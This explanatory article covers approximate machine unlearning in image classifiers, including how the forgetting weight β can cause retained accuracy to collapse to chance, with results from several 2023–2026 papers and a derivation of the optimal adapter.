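# Utility collapse in approximate machine unlearning when the regularization strength is set too high

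## What is approximate unlearning, and what does its regularization strength control?

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained machine learning model behave as if chosen samples had never been part of its training data. Retraining from scratch without those samples achieves this, but it requires repeating the whole training process. Approximate unlearning uses less computation by editing the existing model to bring it close to the one that retraining would have produced. Most of these edits balance weakening the influence of the chosen samples against preserving accuracy on all the others, and the engineer sets this balance beforehand by picking a number. If the number is badly chosen, an image classifier that labelled nearly all its training images correctly can end up no better than guessing, a failure that *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) calls "utility collapse".

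The most familiar reason for removing samples is privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the authorities that enforce the regulation, lists six grounds on which people can use this right. One applies when a person withdraws consent for the processing and there is no other legal ground for it. Whoever holds the data may refuse in some cases, such as to defend a legal claim, but erasure is among the data rights that people exercise most.

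Engineers may also want to remove mislabeled samples or samples that an attacker has planted. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack in which 10% of the training images carried a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, and a false label chosen by the attacker. The resulting model gave that label every time the trigger appeared. Unlearning the poisoned images made the attack succeed less often, with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and unlearning worked better still after the researchers pruned 90% of the network's weights.

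Deleting image files does not change a model that has already trained on them. Neural networks memorize part of their training data. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) recall in *Deep Unlearn* that large networks can fit even images with random labels, where no general rule connects the picture to the label. A plainer sign of memorization is the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and airplanes. The network scored 100% on the training images and 93.24% on the test images.

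### Retraining as the reference

The samples marked for removal form the forget set, and all the other training samples form the retain set. Training a model from scratch on the retain set alone guarantees that it contains nothing of the forget set, so researchers measure every other method against this retrained model. Jia and colleagues needed 42 minutes to retrain a network on CIFAR-10 and two and a half minutes to run their own approximate method. Retraining for 42 minutes is acceptable for one request on a small dataset, but less practical when requests keep arriving or the model is thousands of times larger.

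Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the images, so two rounds of retraining give two different models. The formal definitions therefore compare probabilities. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

P(unlearning gives a model in T) = P(retraining gives a model in T).

A method called SISA meets this standard without always retraining everything. It splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so only the models trained on deleted samples need retraining. With five parts on CIFAR-10, however, Li and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 83.82% before any unlearning, nearly ten points below that of the single network. Removing 1,000 samples also took almost as long as full retraining, presumably because the deleted samples came from every part.

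Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. The usual formal version allows two margins of error, ε and δ:

P(unlearning gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining gives a model in T) + δ.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining. Lower values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee, and *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that setting both to zero gives exact unlearning.

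Such proofs rest on assumptions that deep networks rarely satisfy. Most approximate methods for these networks have no guarantee, and researchers judge them by experiment, still using the retrained model as the standard. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely for language models, and it defines the term by closeness to the retrained model under an explicit measure of distance.

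### Forgetting random samples and forgetting whole classes

How a retrained model performs on the forget set depends on which samples the set contains. The forget set contains every training sample from one or more classes in class forgetting, and a random draw from the training set, often 10%, in random-sample forgetting. On CIFAR-10, a forget set of 5,000 images can be all the cat training images or a random draw of about 500 images from each of the ten classes.

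A model retrained without any cat images has no examples of the label "cat", so its accuracy on the forget set, known as forget accuracy, is zero or close to it. An unlearned model should match that. After random-sample forgetting, about 4,500 cat images remain in the training data, and the retrained model recognizes the 500 removed ones about as well as it recognizes new ones. Li and colleagues measured a forget accuracy of 0.00% for the model retrained without one class and 90.10% for the model retrained without 1,000 random samples. When Jia and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the retrained model correctly classified 94.59% of the removed images and 94.42% of the test images. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise states that forget accuracy should approximate accuracy on held-out test data.

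Forget accuracy should therefore change little when the forgotten samples are chosen at random. Li and colleagues' original network classified all 1,000 random samples correctly, and perfect forgetting would have lowered its forget accuracy only from 100% to 90%. Several approximate methods left the figure at 100%. L-CODEC, which looks for the parameters to change for each forgotten sample, overshot. Its forget accuracy ended 54 points below that of the retrained model, and its accuracy on the retained training images fell from 100% to 75%. The two drops are linked because forgotten cats look like retained cats, and a network that fails on 500 of them will usually fail on many of the rest.

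### Retain accuracy, chance level and membership inference

Retain accuracy is the share of retained samples that the model labels correctly. If the model labels 44,100 of 45,000 retained training images correctly, its retain accuracy is 98%. Researchers measure it on either the retained training images or test images, and the choice makes a large difference on hard datasets. Almudévar and Ortega's original network for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, scored 100% on training images and 59.7% on test images.

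Chance level is the accuracy of guessing, which is 1/C when there are C classes of equal size. It is 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. A retain accuracy of 10% is therefore no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 but twenty times better on Tiny ImageNet. Utility collapse is a fall in retain accuracy to or near chance level caused by unlearning. For example, after using L-CODEC to forget a CIFAR-10 class, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10.00% on the test images and 11.13% on the retained training images. A network that gives the same answer for every image would score almost exactly that, because it would be right for one class in ten on the test set and one in nine on a retain set that has lost a class.

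Accuracy alone is a crude measure of whether a model retains information about a randomly drawn sample. Researchers therefore also use a membership inference attack, which tries to determine from a model's outputs whether a sample was in its training set. If a network gives the right label a probability of 99.9% for one cat photograph and 70% for another, the attack classifies the first as the more likely training image. Cadet and colleagues compute the model's loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, for every image in the forget set and for an equal number of images that the model never trained on. They then fit a simple classifier to separate the two groups by loss. An attack accuracy of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance, but the target is the retrained model's score, which need not be exactly 0.5.

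### The two-term loss

Many approximate methods train the existing model a little further on a loss with two parts:

L = L_retain + β L_forget

L_retain is small when the model still works well on the retain set. L_forget is small when the forget set no longer influences the model, by whatever measure the method uses. The positive number β is the forgetting weight, which Almudévar and Ortega call the regularization strength. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) says that most unlearning methods use a forget loss and a retain loss. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025) also describes this split, with a trade-off parameter between the parts, as common practice.

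Methods differ mainly in how they define L_forget and L_retain. A simple choice for L_forget is the training loss with its sign reversed, so that lowering it worsens predictions on the forget set. This is called gradient ascent. Another choice is the training loss on the forget set with randomly assigned labels. Almudévar and Ortega leave the network's weights unchanged and train a small map that transforms the features, the numbers that represent an image just before the network chooses a label. Their L_retain is the squared distance between a retained image's features before and after the map. Their L_forget is the average squared distance between a forgotten image's new features and the features of images drawn from the whole training set, so minimizing it pulls forgotten images' features toward the training set's average.

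Each training step follows the sum of two gradients, with the forgetting gradient multiplied by β. When β is small, removing the forget set's influence reduces the total loss only slightly, and any harm to the retain set outweighs that reduction. The model barely changes, and the samples stay unforgotten. For instance, Almudévar and Ortega's map can start as one that changes nothing, where L_retain is exactly zero, and it would stay there if β were also zero. When β is large, a change that slightly improves forgetting lowers the total loss even if it greatly reduces accuracy on retained data.

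In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the two kinds of error "under-forget" and "over-forget". They tried to remove airplanes from an image-generating model. Further training on only the other classes did not remove them, while gradient ascent and random labels spoiled the images of everything else. Those errors came from different methods, but a single method can make either one, depending on its β.

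The value of β means little outside the method that uses it, because its effect depends on the sizes of the two loss terms. Almudévar and Ortega's method forgets with a default β of only 0.001. Papers also weight the terms differently. *TrustErase* (2026) writes the loss as λ L_forget + (1 − λ) L_retain, so β = λ/(1 − λ), and λ values of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to β values of 1 and 9. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) puts λ on the retain term instead, so β = 1/λ and raising λ weakens forgetting.

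### Four settings called "regularization"

In unlearning, researchers apply the word "regularization" to settings that act in different ways, so more regularization is not reliably the cautious option. It seems cautious because in most of machine learning, regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely or from moving too far from a known good state.

| What the setting controls | Direction that risks collapse | Cost of the opposite direction |
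|---|---|---|
| Weight on the forgetting term | Up | Samples stay unforgotten |
| Weight on the term that protects retained data | Down | Samples stay unforgotten |
| Penalty on the size or number of the network's weights | Up | Less help with forgetting |
| Amount of noise added to the network's weights | Up | Traces of the forget set survive |

Jia and colleagues use the weight penalty when they train the model further on the retain set. They add to the loss the sum of the absolute values of all weights, multiplied by a regularization parameter γ, which pushes unimportant weights toward zero. After random-sample forgetting on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 87.30% with a constant γ and 91.26% with a γ that shrank during the run, compared with 94.42% for the retrained model. Neither result is near collapse, but they warn that a very sparse network can generalize worse. In the extreme case, with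 every weight at zero, a network gives the same answer to every image.

Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights to blur what they encode about the forget set. Jia and colleagues report that its "Fisher information regularization parameter" needs careful tuning for each combination of data and model. Langevin Unlearning, which also uses noise, did badly on the harder datasets in Almudévar and Ortega's comparison. After random-sample forgetting, its accuracy on retained training images was 97.9% on CIFAR-10, 31.3% on CIFAR-100 and 14.8% on Tiny ImageNet. With only one result per dataset, we can't tell from these figures how much of the accuracy loss came from the noise.

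The term "regularization" has its everyday sense only when it refers to the weight on retained data. Raising that weight guards against collapse, though a high enough value keeps the model from forgetting anything. Almudévar and Ortega's β works the opposite way, so "stronger regularization" in their experiments means a stronger push to forget and less protection for the retain set. They tested values of β from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the collapse appeared toward the upper end of that range.

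## What happened to accuracy when the forgetting weight was raised?

Almudévar and Ortega raised the forgetting weight, β, tenfold at a time and measured the model's accuracy on retained images. After random-sample forgetting on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained training images was 100% at β = 0.0001 and 0.001 but only 12–14% at 0.1; guessing would give 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy had already fallen by more than half at 0.01. The drop also depended on the depth of the small map that does the forgetting and on whether the researchers used the retained images to train it.

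### The adapter and its two losses

An image classifier consists of an encoder, which computes an image's features, and a final layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. For CIFAR-10, Almudévar and Ortega use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network with 512 features. They keep both parts fixed during unlearning and place a small network, the adapter, between them. The adapter takes an image's features z and returns new features f(z) of the same length, which the final layer uses to pick a label.

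An adapter with no hidden layers is a linear map, so each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones. For ResNet-18, this map has about 260,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole network. Almudévar and Ortega expect a simple map to be enough because the last layers of a trained network tend to make the classes almost linearly separable (flat boundaries can divide them). Hidden layers let the adapter bend the feature space as well as stretch and rotate it.

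Because the encoder never changes, removing the adapter restores the original model, so a collapsed run wastes only computing time. But leaving the encoder unchanged also weakens privacy, because the forgotten images still influence its weights, and anyone who has the weights can bypass the adapter. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge this limit and suggest applying their losses to the whole encoder in future work, which would take more computation.

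The researchers derive the losses from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. They want the new features to have no mutual information with the forgotten images. For a retained image, they want the new features to share no information with the old ones beyond what the image itself determines, which is how they require the adapter not to affect retained images. Neither quantity is practical to compute for a deep network, so they minimize upper bounds instead.

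The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Almudévar and Ortega treat the features as Gaussian distributions with the same unit spread in every direction. Between two such distributions, centered at a and b, the divergence is ½‖a − b‖², or half the squared distance between the centers. The retain loss then becomes:

L_retain = ½ · average of ‖f(z) − z‖² over retained images

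This loss does not use labels, so an image can add a lot to it by moving far without changing its label, or add very little by crossing a nearby class boundary.

The forget loss compares each forgotten image, with features z, to a batch of reference images, with features z′, drawn from the whole training set:

L_forget = ½ · average of ‖f(z) − z′‖² over all pairs of a forgotten and a reference image

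This loss pulls the features of a forgotten cat image toward those of trucks, airplanes and other cats at once. It is smallest when the image's new features equal the average features of the reference batch, and even then it stays above zero because the reference images differ from one another.

The loss pulls a forgotten image's features toward the average of all training images' features because of a simplification in its derivation. The original bound measures the divergence between the forgotten image's new features and the mixture of all training images' features. To obtain a loss that is easy to compute, Almudévar and Ortega replace this with the average of the divergences from each image, which is never smaller. Suppose the features form ten equally large clusters, far apart from one another and each with unit spread. Under the original bound, a forgotten image with features in the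 middle of any cluster would have a divergence of only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The average divergence is instead lowest at the mean of the ten cluster centers, where there may be no images at all.

At every training step until the adapter converges, the researchers draw one batch each of forgotten, retained and reference images, compute L_retain + β L_forget, and adjust the adapter's weights to lower the sum. β sets how much the forget loss counts relative to the retain loss. At β = 0.001, a change that raises the retain loss by 1 lowers the sum only if it cuts the forget loss by more than 1,000. At β = 0.1, a cut of more than 10 is enough.

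Almudévar and Ortega illustrated the intended result with a small artificial example. They generated six classes of points, trained a network with only two features so that they could plot them, and then made it forget one class. The forgotten points moved into the neighboring clusters, while the other five clusters kept their shape and barely moved.

### Unlearning without the retained images

An organization may no longer have the retained data, or may not be allowed to use it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore built a second, zero-shot version of the method, which requires only the trained network, the forget set and the number of training images in each class. It uses the weights of the final layer in place of the missing images.

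The final layer has one vector of weights for each class, w_c. Late in training, the features of a class tend to bunch around a single center, and these centers tend to line up with the weight vectors. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with utility collapse and is a normal feature of well-trained networks. It allows the weight vectors to serve as stand-ins for the class centers:

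L_retain = ½ · sum over classes of p_r(c) ‖f(w_c) − w_c‖²

L_forget = ½ · average over forgotten images of the sum over classes of p(c) ‖f(z) − w_c‖²

Here p_r(c) is the share of class c in the retain set, and p(c) is its share in the full training set. On CIFAR-10, ten vectors represent all 45,000 retained images. When a whole class is forgotten, its share of the retain set is zero, so nothing constrains its vector.

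The stand-ins are less accurate on the harder datasets. To test them, Almudévar and Ortega compared the network's predictions with a simpler rule that assigns each image to the nearest class center. The two agreed on 99.96% of images for CIFAR-10, 99.08% for CIFAR-100 and 93.55% for Tiny ImageNet.

Bad stand-ins can sharply reduce accuracy even when β is low. When random-sample forgetting was repeated with random noise added to the weight vectors, accuracy on retained training images fell at the highest noise level from 98.8% to 38.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.5% to 78.8% on Tiny ImageNet. A large loss of accuracy in the zero-shot setting therefore does not by itself prove that β was too high.

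### The design of the sweep

Almudévar and Ortega used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-34 for Tiny ImageNet. For random-sample forgetting, they removed 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images from each CIFAR dataset and 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet. For class forgetting, they removed one class from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny ImageNet.

The sweep combined the four values of β (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) with three adapter depths (0, 1 and 2 hidden layers), giving twelve combinations for each dataset in both the standard and the zero-shot setting. Outside the sweep, at the default β, the adapter is linear in the standard setting and has one hidden layer in the zero-shot setting.

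The researchers measured retain accuracy on different images for the two kinds of forgetting. After random-sample forgetting, they used the retained training images to test whether the network still classified them correctly. The retrained model scores 100% on these images for all three datasets, so any lower score means unlearning did damage. After class forgetting, they used test images from the retained classes, where the retrained model scores 94.1% on CIFAR-10, 74.4% on CIFAR-100 and 59.7% on Tiny ImageNet. A score of 55% on Tiny ImageNet would therefore mean that unlearning had done little harm.

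### Random-sample forgetting

The table gives accuracy on retained training images after Almudévar and Ortega removed a random 10% of the training data.

| Setting | Dataset | β | Adapter depth | Retain accuracy (training images) | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 and 0.001 | 0–2 | 100% | 10% |
| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0–2 | about 12–14% | 10% |
| Standard | Tiny ImageNet | 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
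| Standard | Tiny ImageNet | 0.01 | 0 | 46.8% | 0.5% |
| Standard | Tiny ImageNet | 0.01 | 2 | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Zero-shot | CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0 | 83.9% | 1% |
| Zero-shot | CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.8% | 1% |
| Zero-shot | Tiny ImageNet | 0.1 | 0 | 80.1% | 0.5% |
| Zero-shot | Tiny ImageNet | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Utility clearly collapsed on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.1. Before unlearning, the network correctly classified nearly all of the 45,000 retained images. Afterwards, it correctly classified between 5,400 and 6,300, while random guessing would have got about 4,500 right.

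On Tiny ImageNet, the damage was already severe at a β ten times lower, 0.01. With a linear adapter, the network labeled about 42,000 of the 90,000 retained images correctly. Almudévar and Ortega say that the collapse "begins" here, which is a fair description, since accuracy had fallen heavily to 46.8% but was still more than ninety times the chance level. With two hidden layers, the network labeled about 5,100 images correctly, eleven times as many as guessing would achieve. That model is useless for most purposes, though it has not lost all its ability to classify the retained images.

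Almudévar and Ortega conclude from these results that the threshold is lower for complex datasets, and they advise keeping β at or below 0.001 for random-sample forgetting. In their main comparison, which uses β = 0.001, accuracy on retained training images was at least 99.9% on every dataset in the standard setting and at least 98.5% in the zero-shot setting.

Adapter depth mattered most in the zero-shot setting. At β = 0.1, the linear adapter stayed above 80% accuracy on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while the adapter with two hidden layers fell to at most three times chance. The linear adapter stayed accurate partly because it forgot less; a membership inference attack still scored 78.4% against it on Tiny ImageNet. Almudévar and Ortega nevertheless suggest a linear adapter as an alternative to a low β for protecting accuracy in this setting.

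The accuracies complicate two statements in the paper's main text, where the researchers measure sensitivity by cross-entropy, comparing the model's predicted probabilities with those of the retrained model. The first is that the zero-shot setting tolerates a high β better than the standard one. For random-sample forgetting, that depends on the adapter, because the zero-shot version with two hidden layers also ended close to chance. The second is that depth makes little difference in the standard setting. This may hold near the default β, but on Tiny ImageNet at β = 0.01, the model was right about half the time at one depth and almost always wrong at another.

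### Class forgetting

Removing whole classes reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10, even at the highest β. The next table gives Almudévar and Ortega's test accuracies for class forgetting at β = 0.1. The last column shows the retrained model's accuracy on the same retained classes.

| Setting | Dataset | Adapter depth | Retain accuracy (test images) | Retrained model (test images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
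| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 0–2 | above 90.9% | 94.1% |
| Standard | CIFAR-100 | 0 | 30.7% | 74.4% |
| Standard | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.0% | 74.4% |
| Standard | Tiny ImageNet | 1 and 2 | 0.5–0.8% | 59.7% |
| Zero-shot | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 88.3% | 94.1% |
| Zero-shot | CIFAR-10 | 1 and 2 | above 93% | 94.1% |
| Zero-shot | Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The cleanest comparison between the two kinds of forgetting is on CIFAR-10 in the standard setting. The dataset, network, method, β and size of the forget set are all the same, because one class of CIFAR-10 is also 5,000 images. Forgetting a class left accuracy above 90.9%, while forgetting random samples left it at 12–14%. The first result was measured on test images and the second on training images, but this can't explain the gap. Networks usually do better on images they have trained on, so the random-sample result would probably be no higher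 on test images.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its CIFAR-10 forget sets, which contain 5,000 images each. A parameter ρ sets how many of the images come from a single class. The sets range from one entire class at ρ = 0, which the paper labels an "easy instance", to a random draw from all classes at ρ = 1, a "hard instance". Almudévar and Ortega's sweep is consistent with these labels, but it covers only the two extremes.

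The comparison is less controlled for Tiny ImageNet. In the zero-shot setting with two hidden layers, accuracy at β = 0.1 was 25.7% on test images after class forgetting and 1.1% on training images after random-sample forgetting. Accuracy was also lower after random-sample forgetting on CIFAR-10, but ten classes make up only 5% of Tiny ImageNet, so the random forget set was twice as large. Both losses are averages, so a larger forget set does not automatically carry more weight. It may still be harder to forget without side effects, and the sweep does not vary its size.

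A high β can also reduce accuracy in class forgetting. On CIFAR-100 in the standard setting, the linear adapter's accuracy was about two fifths of the retrained model's, and the adapter with two hidden layers fell to chance. On Tiny ImageNet, adapters with one or two hidden layers ended at or just above chance. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that deeper adapters overfit the unlearning objective and do worse at everything else. For complex datasets, they recommend either a β of at most 0.01 or an adapter with no more than one hidden layer. This limit on β is ten times their limit for random-sample forgetting.

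A shallow adapter is not always safer. On CIFAR-10 in the zero-shot setting, the linear adapter was the least accurate, at 88.3%, while the deeper ones exceeded 93%. This difference is small compared with the collapses on the harder datasets, where the deeper adapters did worse.

### How precisely the sweep locates the limit

The sweep tested values of β a factor of ten apart, so it can't locate a threshold more precisely than that. For a linear adapter on Tiny ImageNet in the standard setting, accuracy was 100% at β = 0.001 and 46.8% at 0.01. The decline could have started at 0.0012 or at 0.008. An engineer who chose 0.005 because the collapse was observed at 0.01 would be relying on an untested value.

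The coarse steps also blur the comparison between datasets. If accuracy dropped sharply at β = 0.009 on one dataset and at 0.011 on another, the sweep would find the damage at 0.01 on the first and only at 0.1 on the second, a tenfold difference between limits that are almost the same. The Tiny ImageNet results show greater damage at a lower β, but we can't tell from them how much lower the limit is. Each dataset also used a different network, so the sweep does not separate the effect of harder images from that of the architecture.

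Almudévar and Ortega report each accuracy in the sweep as a single number, without the variation between repeated runs that they give for their main results. The 5-point gap between adapter depths on CIFAR-10 could therefore partly reflect chance, but the drop from 100% to 12% is too large for this variation to matter much. They list the learning rates and numbers of steps for the competing methods but not for the adapter, though they have released their code.

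All the results come from one method applied to image classifiers, and even for that method the numerical limits may not carry over to a new setup. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich used the same method to remove 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, a different kind of network from those Almudévar and Ortega used.

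The features in that experiment remained useful. When Dolgova and colleagues trained a new final layer on them to recognize flowers, it reached 85.61% accuracy, compared with 90.29% for the retrained model's features. This test does not directly measure retain accuracy, because a new final layer can compensate for some distortions that would cause errors in the old one. It does rule out an adapter that maps every image to the same point. The method can therefore leave features usable on another kind of network, but this result does not show at what β they would collapse there. Almudévar and Ortega's sweep gives reason for caution at a β of 0.01 in their own setup, but it does not establish a general limit.

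## Why does a strong forgetting term damage the data that should be kept?

When the images to forget are chosen at random, they have the same kinds of features as the retained images, so an adapter that moves the features of one forgotten cat image also moves those of nearby retained cat images. The adapter that minimizes Almudévar and Ortega's two losses can be derived by hand. The result explains why forgetting a random sample does more damage than forgetting a class, but at β = 0.1 it predicts far less damage than the sweep showed.

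### The adapter that minimizes the two losses

The following derivation is not in Almudévar and Ortega's paper, but it uses only their formulas. Let μ be the average of all training images' features. The average squared distance from a point to a cloud of points equals the squared distance to the cloud's mean plus the cloud's own spread. The forget loss therefore splits into two parts:

L_forget = ½ · average of ‖f(z) − μ‖² over forgotten images + ½ · average of ‖z′ − μ‖² over reference images

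The reference features z′ do not pass through the adapter, so the second part of the loss is constant and only the pull toward μ affects training. The loss therefore matches only the mean of the dataset, although Almudévar and Ortega describe it as matching the dataset's "aggregate statistics". Perfectly forgotten images would all have the same features, whereas the features of real images spread over many clusters.

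Now suppose that the adapter can be any function. Let p_r(z) be the density of retained images at the point z in feature space, and p_f(z) the density of forgotten ones. Both losses are averages, so each density adds up to one whatever the size of its set. The point z contributes this much to the total loss, leaving out the constant:

½ p_r(z) ‖f(z) − z‖² + ½ β p_f(z) ‖f(z) − μ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to f(z) to zero gives the best new position for each point:

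f*(z) = (p_r(z) z + β p_f(z) μ) / (p_r(z) + β p_f(z))

The new features lie on the line between the old features and the mean. How far they move depends on β and on how common forgotten images are at that point compared with retained ones.

In class forgetting, a well-separated class has almost no images in the regions that retained images occupy. Suppose there is one forgotten cat for every thousand retained trucks in the middle of the truck cluster, and the ratio is reversed in the middle of the cat cluster. At β = 0.1, the trucks would move 0.01% of the way to the mean and the cats would move 99% of the way. Even at β = 10, the trucks would move only 1% of the way.

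A linear adapter can come close to this if each class forms a tight cluster. A linear map can send ten points in a 512-dimensional space to any ten destinations, unless one of the points is a weighted sum of the others. It can therefore send the center of the cat cluster to μ and leave the other nine centers where they are.

In random-sample forgetting, chance alone decides which images the forget set contains, and the network has trained on all of them. Forgotten and retained images therefore have the same distribution of features, so p_r = p_f everywhere. The densities cancel:

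f*(z) = (z + βμ) / (1 + β)

f*(z) − μ = (z − μ) / (1 + β)

The best adapter moves every image, forgotten or retained, toward the mean by the same proportion. Anyone who knew μ and β could reverse its effect exactly.

The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. After the shrinkage, each score is a mixture of the image's old score and the score that the mean point μ would get:

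new score = (old score + β · score at μ) / (1 + β)

Suppose a cat image scores 12 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", while μ scores 1 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". At β = 0.1, the image's scores become 11.0 and 3.8, so its label is still "cat". At β = 50, they become 1.2 and 2.0, so the label changes to "dog". As β grows further, every image gets the label with the highest score at μ. With C equally large classes, that label is right for one image in C, so accuracy falls to chance level.

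Shrinkage alone does not change a predicted label. If μ had the same score for every class, the order of an image's scores would stay the same at any finite β, so the network would become less confident but make no additional mistakes.

### Comparison with the sweep

The formula predicts, consistent with the sweep, that random-sample forgetting is more fragile than class forgetting, but it does not explain the fall to near chance on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.1. At that value, every image should keep 1/1.1, or about 91%, of its distance from the mean. An image's label would then change only if its class led another class by less than a tenth of the other class's lead over it at μ. Few training images are likely to be that close to a boundary in a network that labels all of them correctly.

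Unstable training is unlikely to explain the damage to the retained data. When p_r = p_f, raising β from zero to 0.1 makes the total loss only 10% steeper, so a learning rate that worked at β = 0.001 should still work.

The gap could be explained by the code scaling the two losses differently. The squared distance between two feature vectors can be computed by summing the squared differences or by averaging them, and PyTorch's standard squared-error function averages by default. Suppose the code averaged the retain loss over the 512 features but summed the forget loss. The retain loss would then have 1/512 of its weight in the formula, and a β of 0.1 would act like a β of about 51. The table compares how much of its distance from the mean an image would keep in each case.

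| β | Distance kept, losses as written | Distance kept, retain loss averaged over 512 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 2% |

The last column fits the sweep much better. It allows for perfect accuracy at β = 0.001, severe damage on Tiny ImageNet at 0.01 and near-chance accuracy at 0.1. It also allows for the mild effect of class forgetting on CIFAR-10. In the example with trucks and cats, a β of 51 would move the trucks only 5% of the way to the mean.

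This remains a hypothesis, and the paper contains some evidence against it. In Almudévar and Ortega's pseudocode, both losses are sums of squared differences, and neither is divided by the number of features. If their released code also omits this division, the collapse has another cause. The good fit is also weak evidence for this mismatch, because other scaling errors would give a similar pattern. For example, summing the forget loss over the reference batch instead of averaging it would also multiply β by a large number. Checking the released code could settle the question.

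Their artificial example with six classes also departs from the formula, which predicts that the forgotten points will move to the overall mean. They ended up among the neighboring clusters instead. A trained adapter does not necessarily reach the position that would be best for an unrestricted adapter.

### Why deeper adapters collapse sooner

The derivation does not explain the effect of depth in the standard setting. For random-sample forgetting, the best unrestricted map only shrinks and shifts the features. A linear adapter with a constant offset can do this, so adding hidden layers should make no difference. In the sweep, however, adapters with two hidden layers did far more damage on Tiny ImageNet than linear ones.

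Almudévar and Ortega explain the damage as overfitting. This is plausible for class forgetting, where they measured accuracy on test images, but less convincing for random-sample forgetting, where they measured it on the retained training images. The retain loss uses those same images, so an adapter that overfitted in the usual sense should do well on them.

The adapter's starting point may also matter. The pseudocode suggests starting from an adapter that leaves the features unchanged, which is easy to set up for a linear map. An adapter with hidden layers usually has to learn to reproduce its input, and a strong forget term could interfere with that learning. The sweep does not test this.

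In the zero-shot setting, the retain loss protects only the final layer's weight vectors, which stand in for the missing retained images. A sufficiently flexible adapter could keep those vectors fixed and map everything else to the mean. This would minimize both losses, but any retained image whose features differed from its class's weight vector would lose the information that identifies its class. A linear adapter is less able to map a weight vector differently from the real features around it.

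This explanation fits the zero-shot results at β = 0.1, where the linear adapter kept most of its accuracy and the adapter with two hidden layers lost nearly all of it. But it overstates the danger at low β. An unrestricted adapter could ruin results on the retained images at any β above zero, but the real adapter with one hidden layer stayed accurate at β = 0.001.

### Methods that change the network's weights

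Most unlearning methods change the network's own weights and have no term that pulls features toward a mean. They can still harm performance on retained images, because the network uses the same weights for retained and forgotten images. Dolgova and Stich analyze this damage mathematically for gradient ascent and random labels in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026). They call it "localized collateral forgetting" because it is concentrated on samples whose features resemble those of the forget set.

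For gradient ascent, they study linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of a sample's features. They train it on n samples, then take T steps that increase the squared error on one deleted sample, x_f. Each step multiplies the error on that sample by the same factor, 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where η is the learning rate, so the error grows exponentially. A retained sample x_q changes only in proportion to its inner product with x_f. Compared with the retrained model, its expected squared error rises by approximately

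(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ²

where c = (((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²)²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. The approximation improves as n grows. Since c is the same for every retained sample, the inner product alone determines which samples are damaged most.

With features of length one and a learning rate of 0.01, c is about 39 after 100 steps. A retained sample with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one then has an excess error of about 32σ², while a sample with a similarity of 0.1 has an excess of only 0.4σ². After 200 steps, the dissimilar sample's excess is about 27σ², close to what the similar sample had at 100 steps. If the forgetting is strong enough, damage that starts near the forget set can therefore spread to every retained sample except those whose inner product with the deleted sample is exactly zero.

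For random labels, Dolgova and Stich analyze logistic regression with two classes. The model computes a score for each sample and converts it into a probability, with a score of zero meaning 50%. At every training step, each forgotten sample gets a new label by the toss of a fair coin. The proof requires at least as many features as training samples and assumes that the original and retrained models give every retained sample the same score. Without weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks the weights, the result is:

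change in the score of x_q = sum over forgotten samples i of α_i · (change in the score of sample i)

The numbers α_i describe the part of x_q that a weighted sum of the forgotten samples' features can reproduce. With one forgotten sample and features of length one, α is the similarity between the two samples. If random labels lower the forgotten sample's score from 5 to 0, a retained sample with a similarity of 0.8 loses 4 points. If its score was also 5, it drops to 1, and the model's probability for the correct class falls from 99% to 73%.

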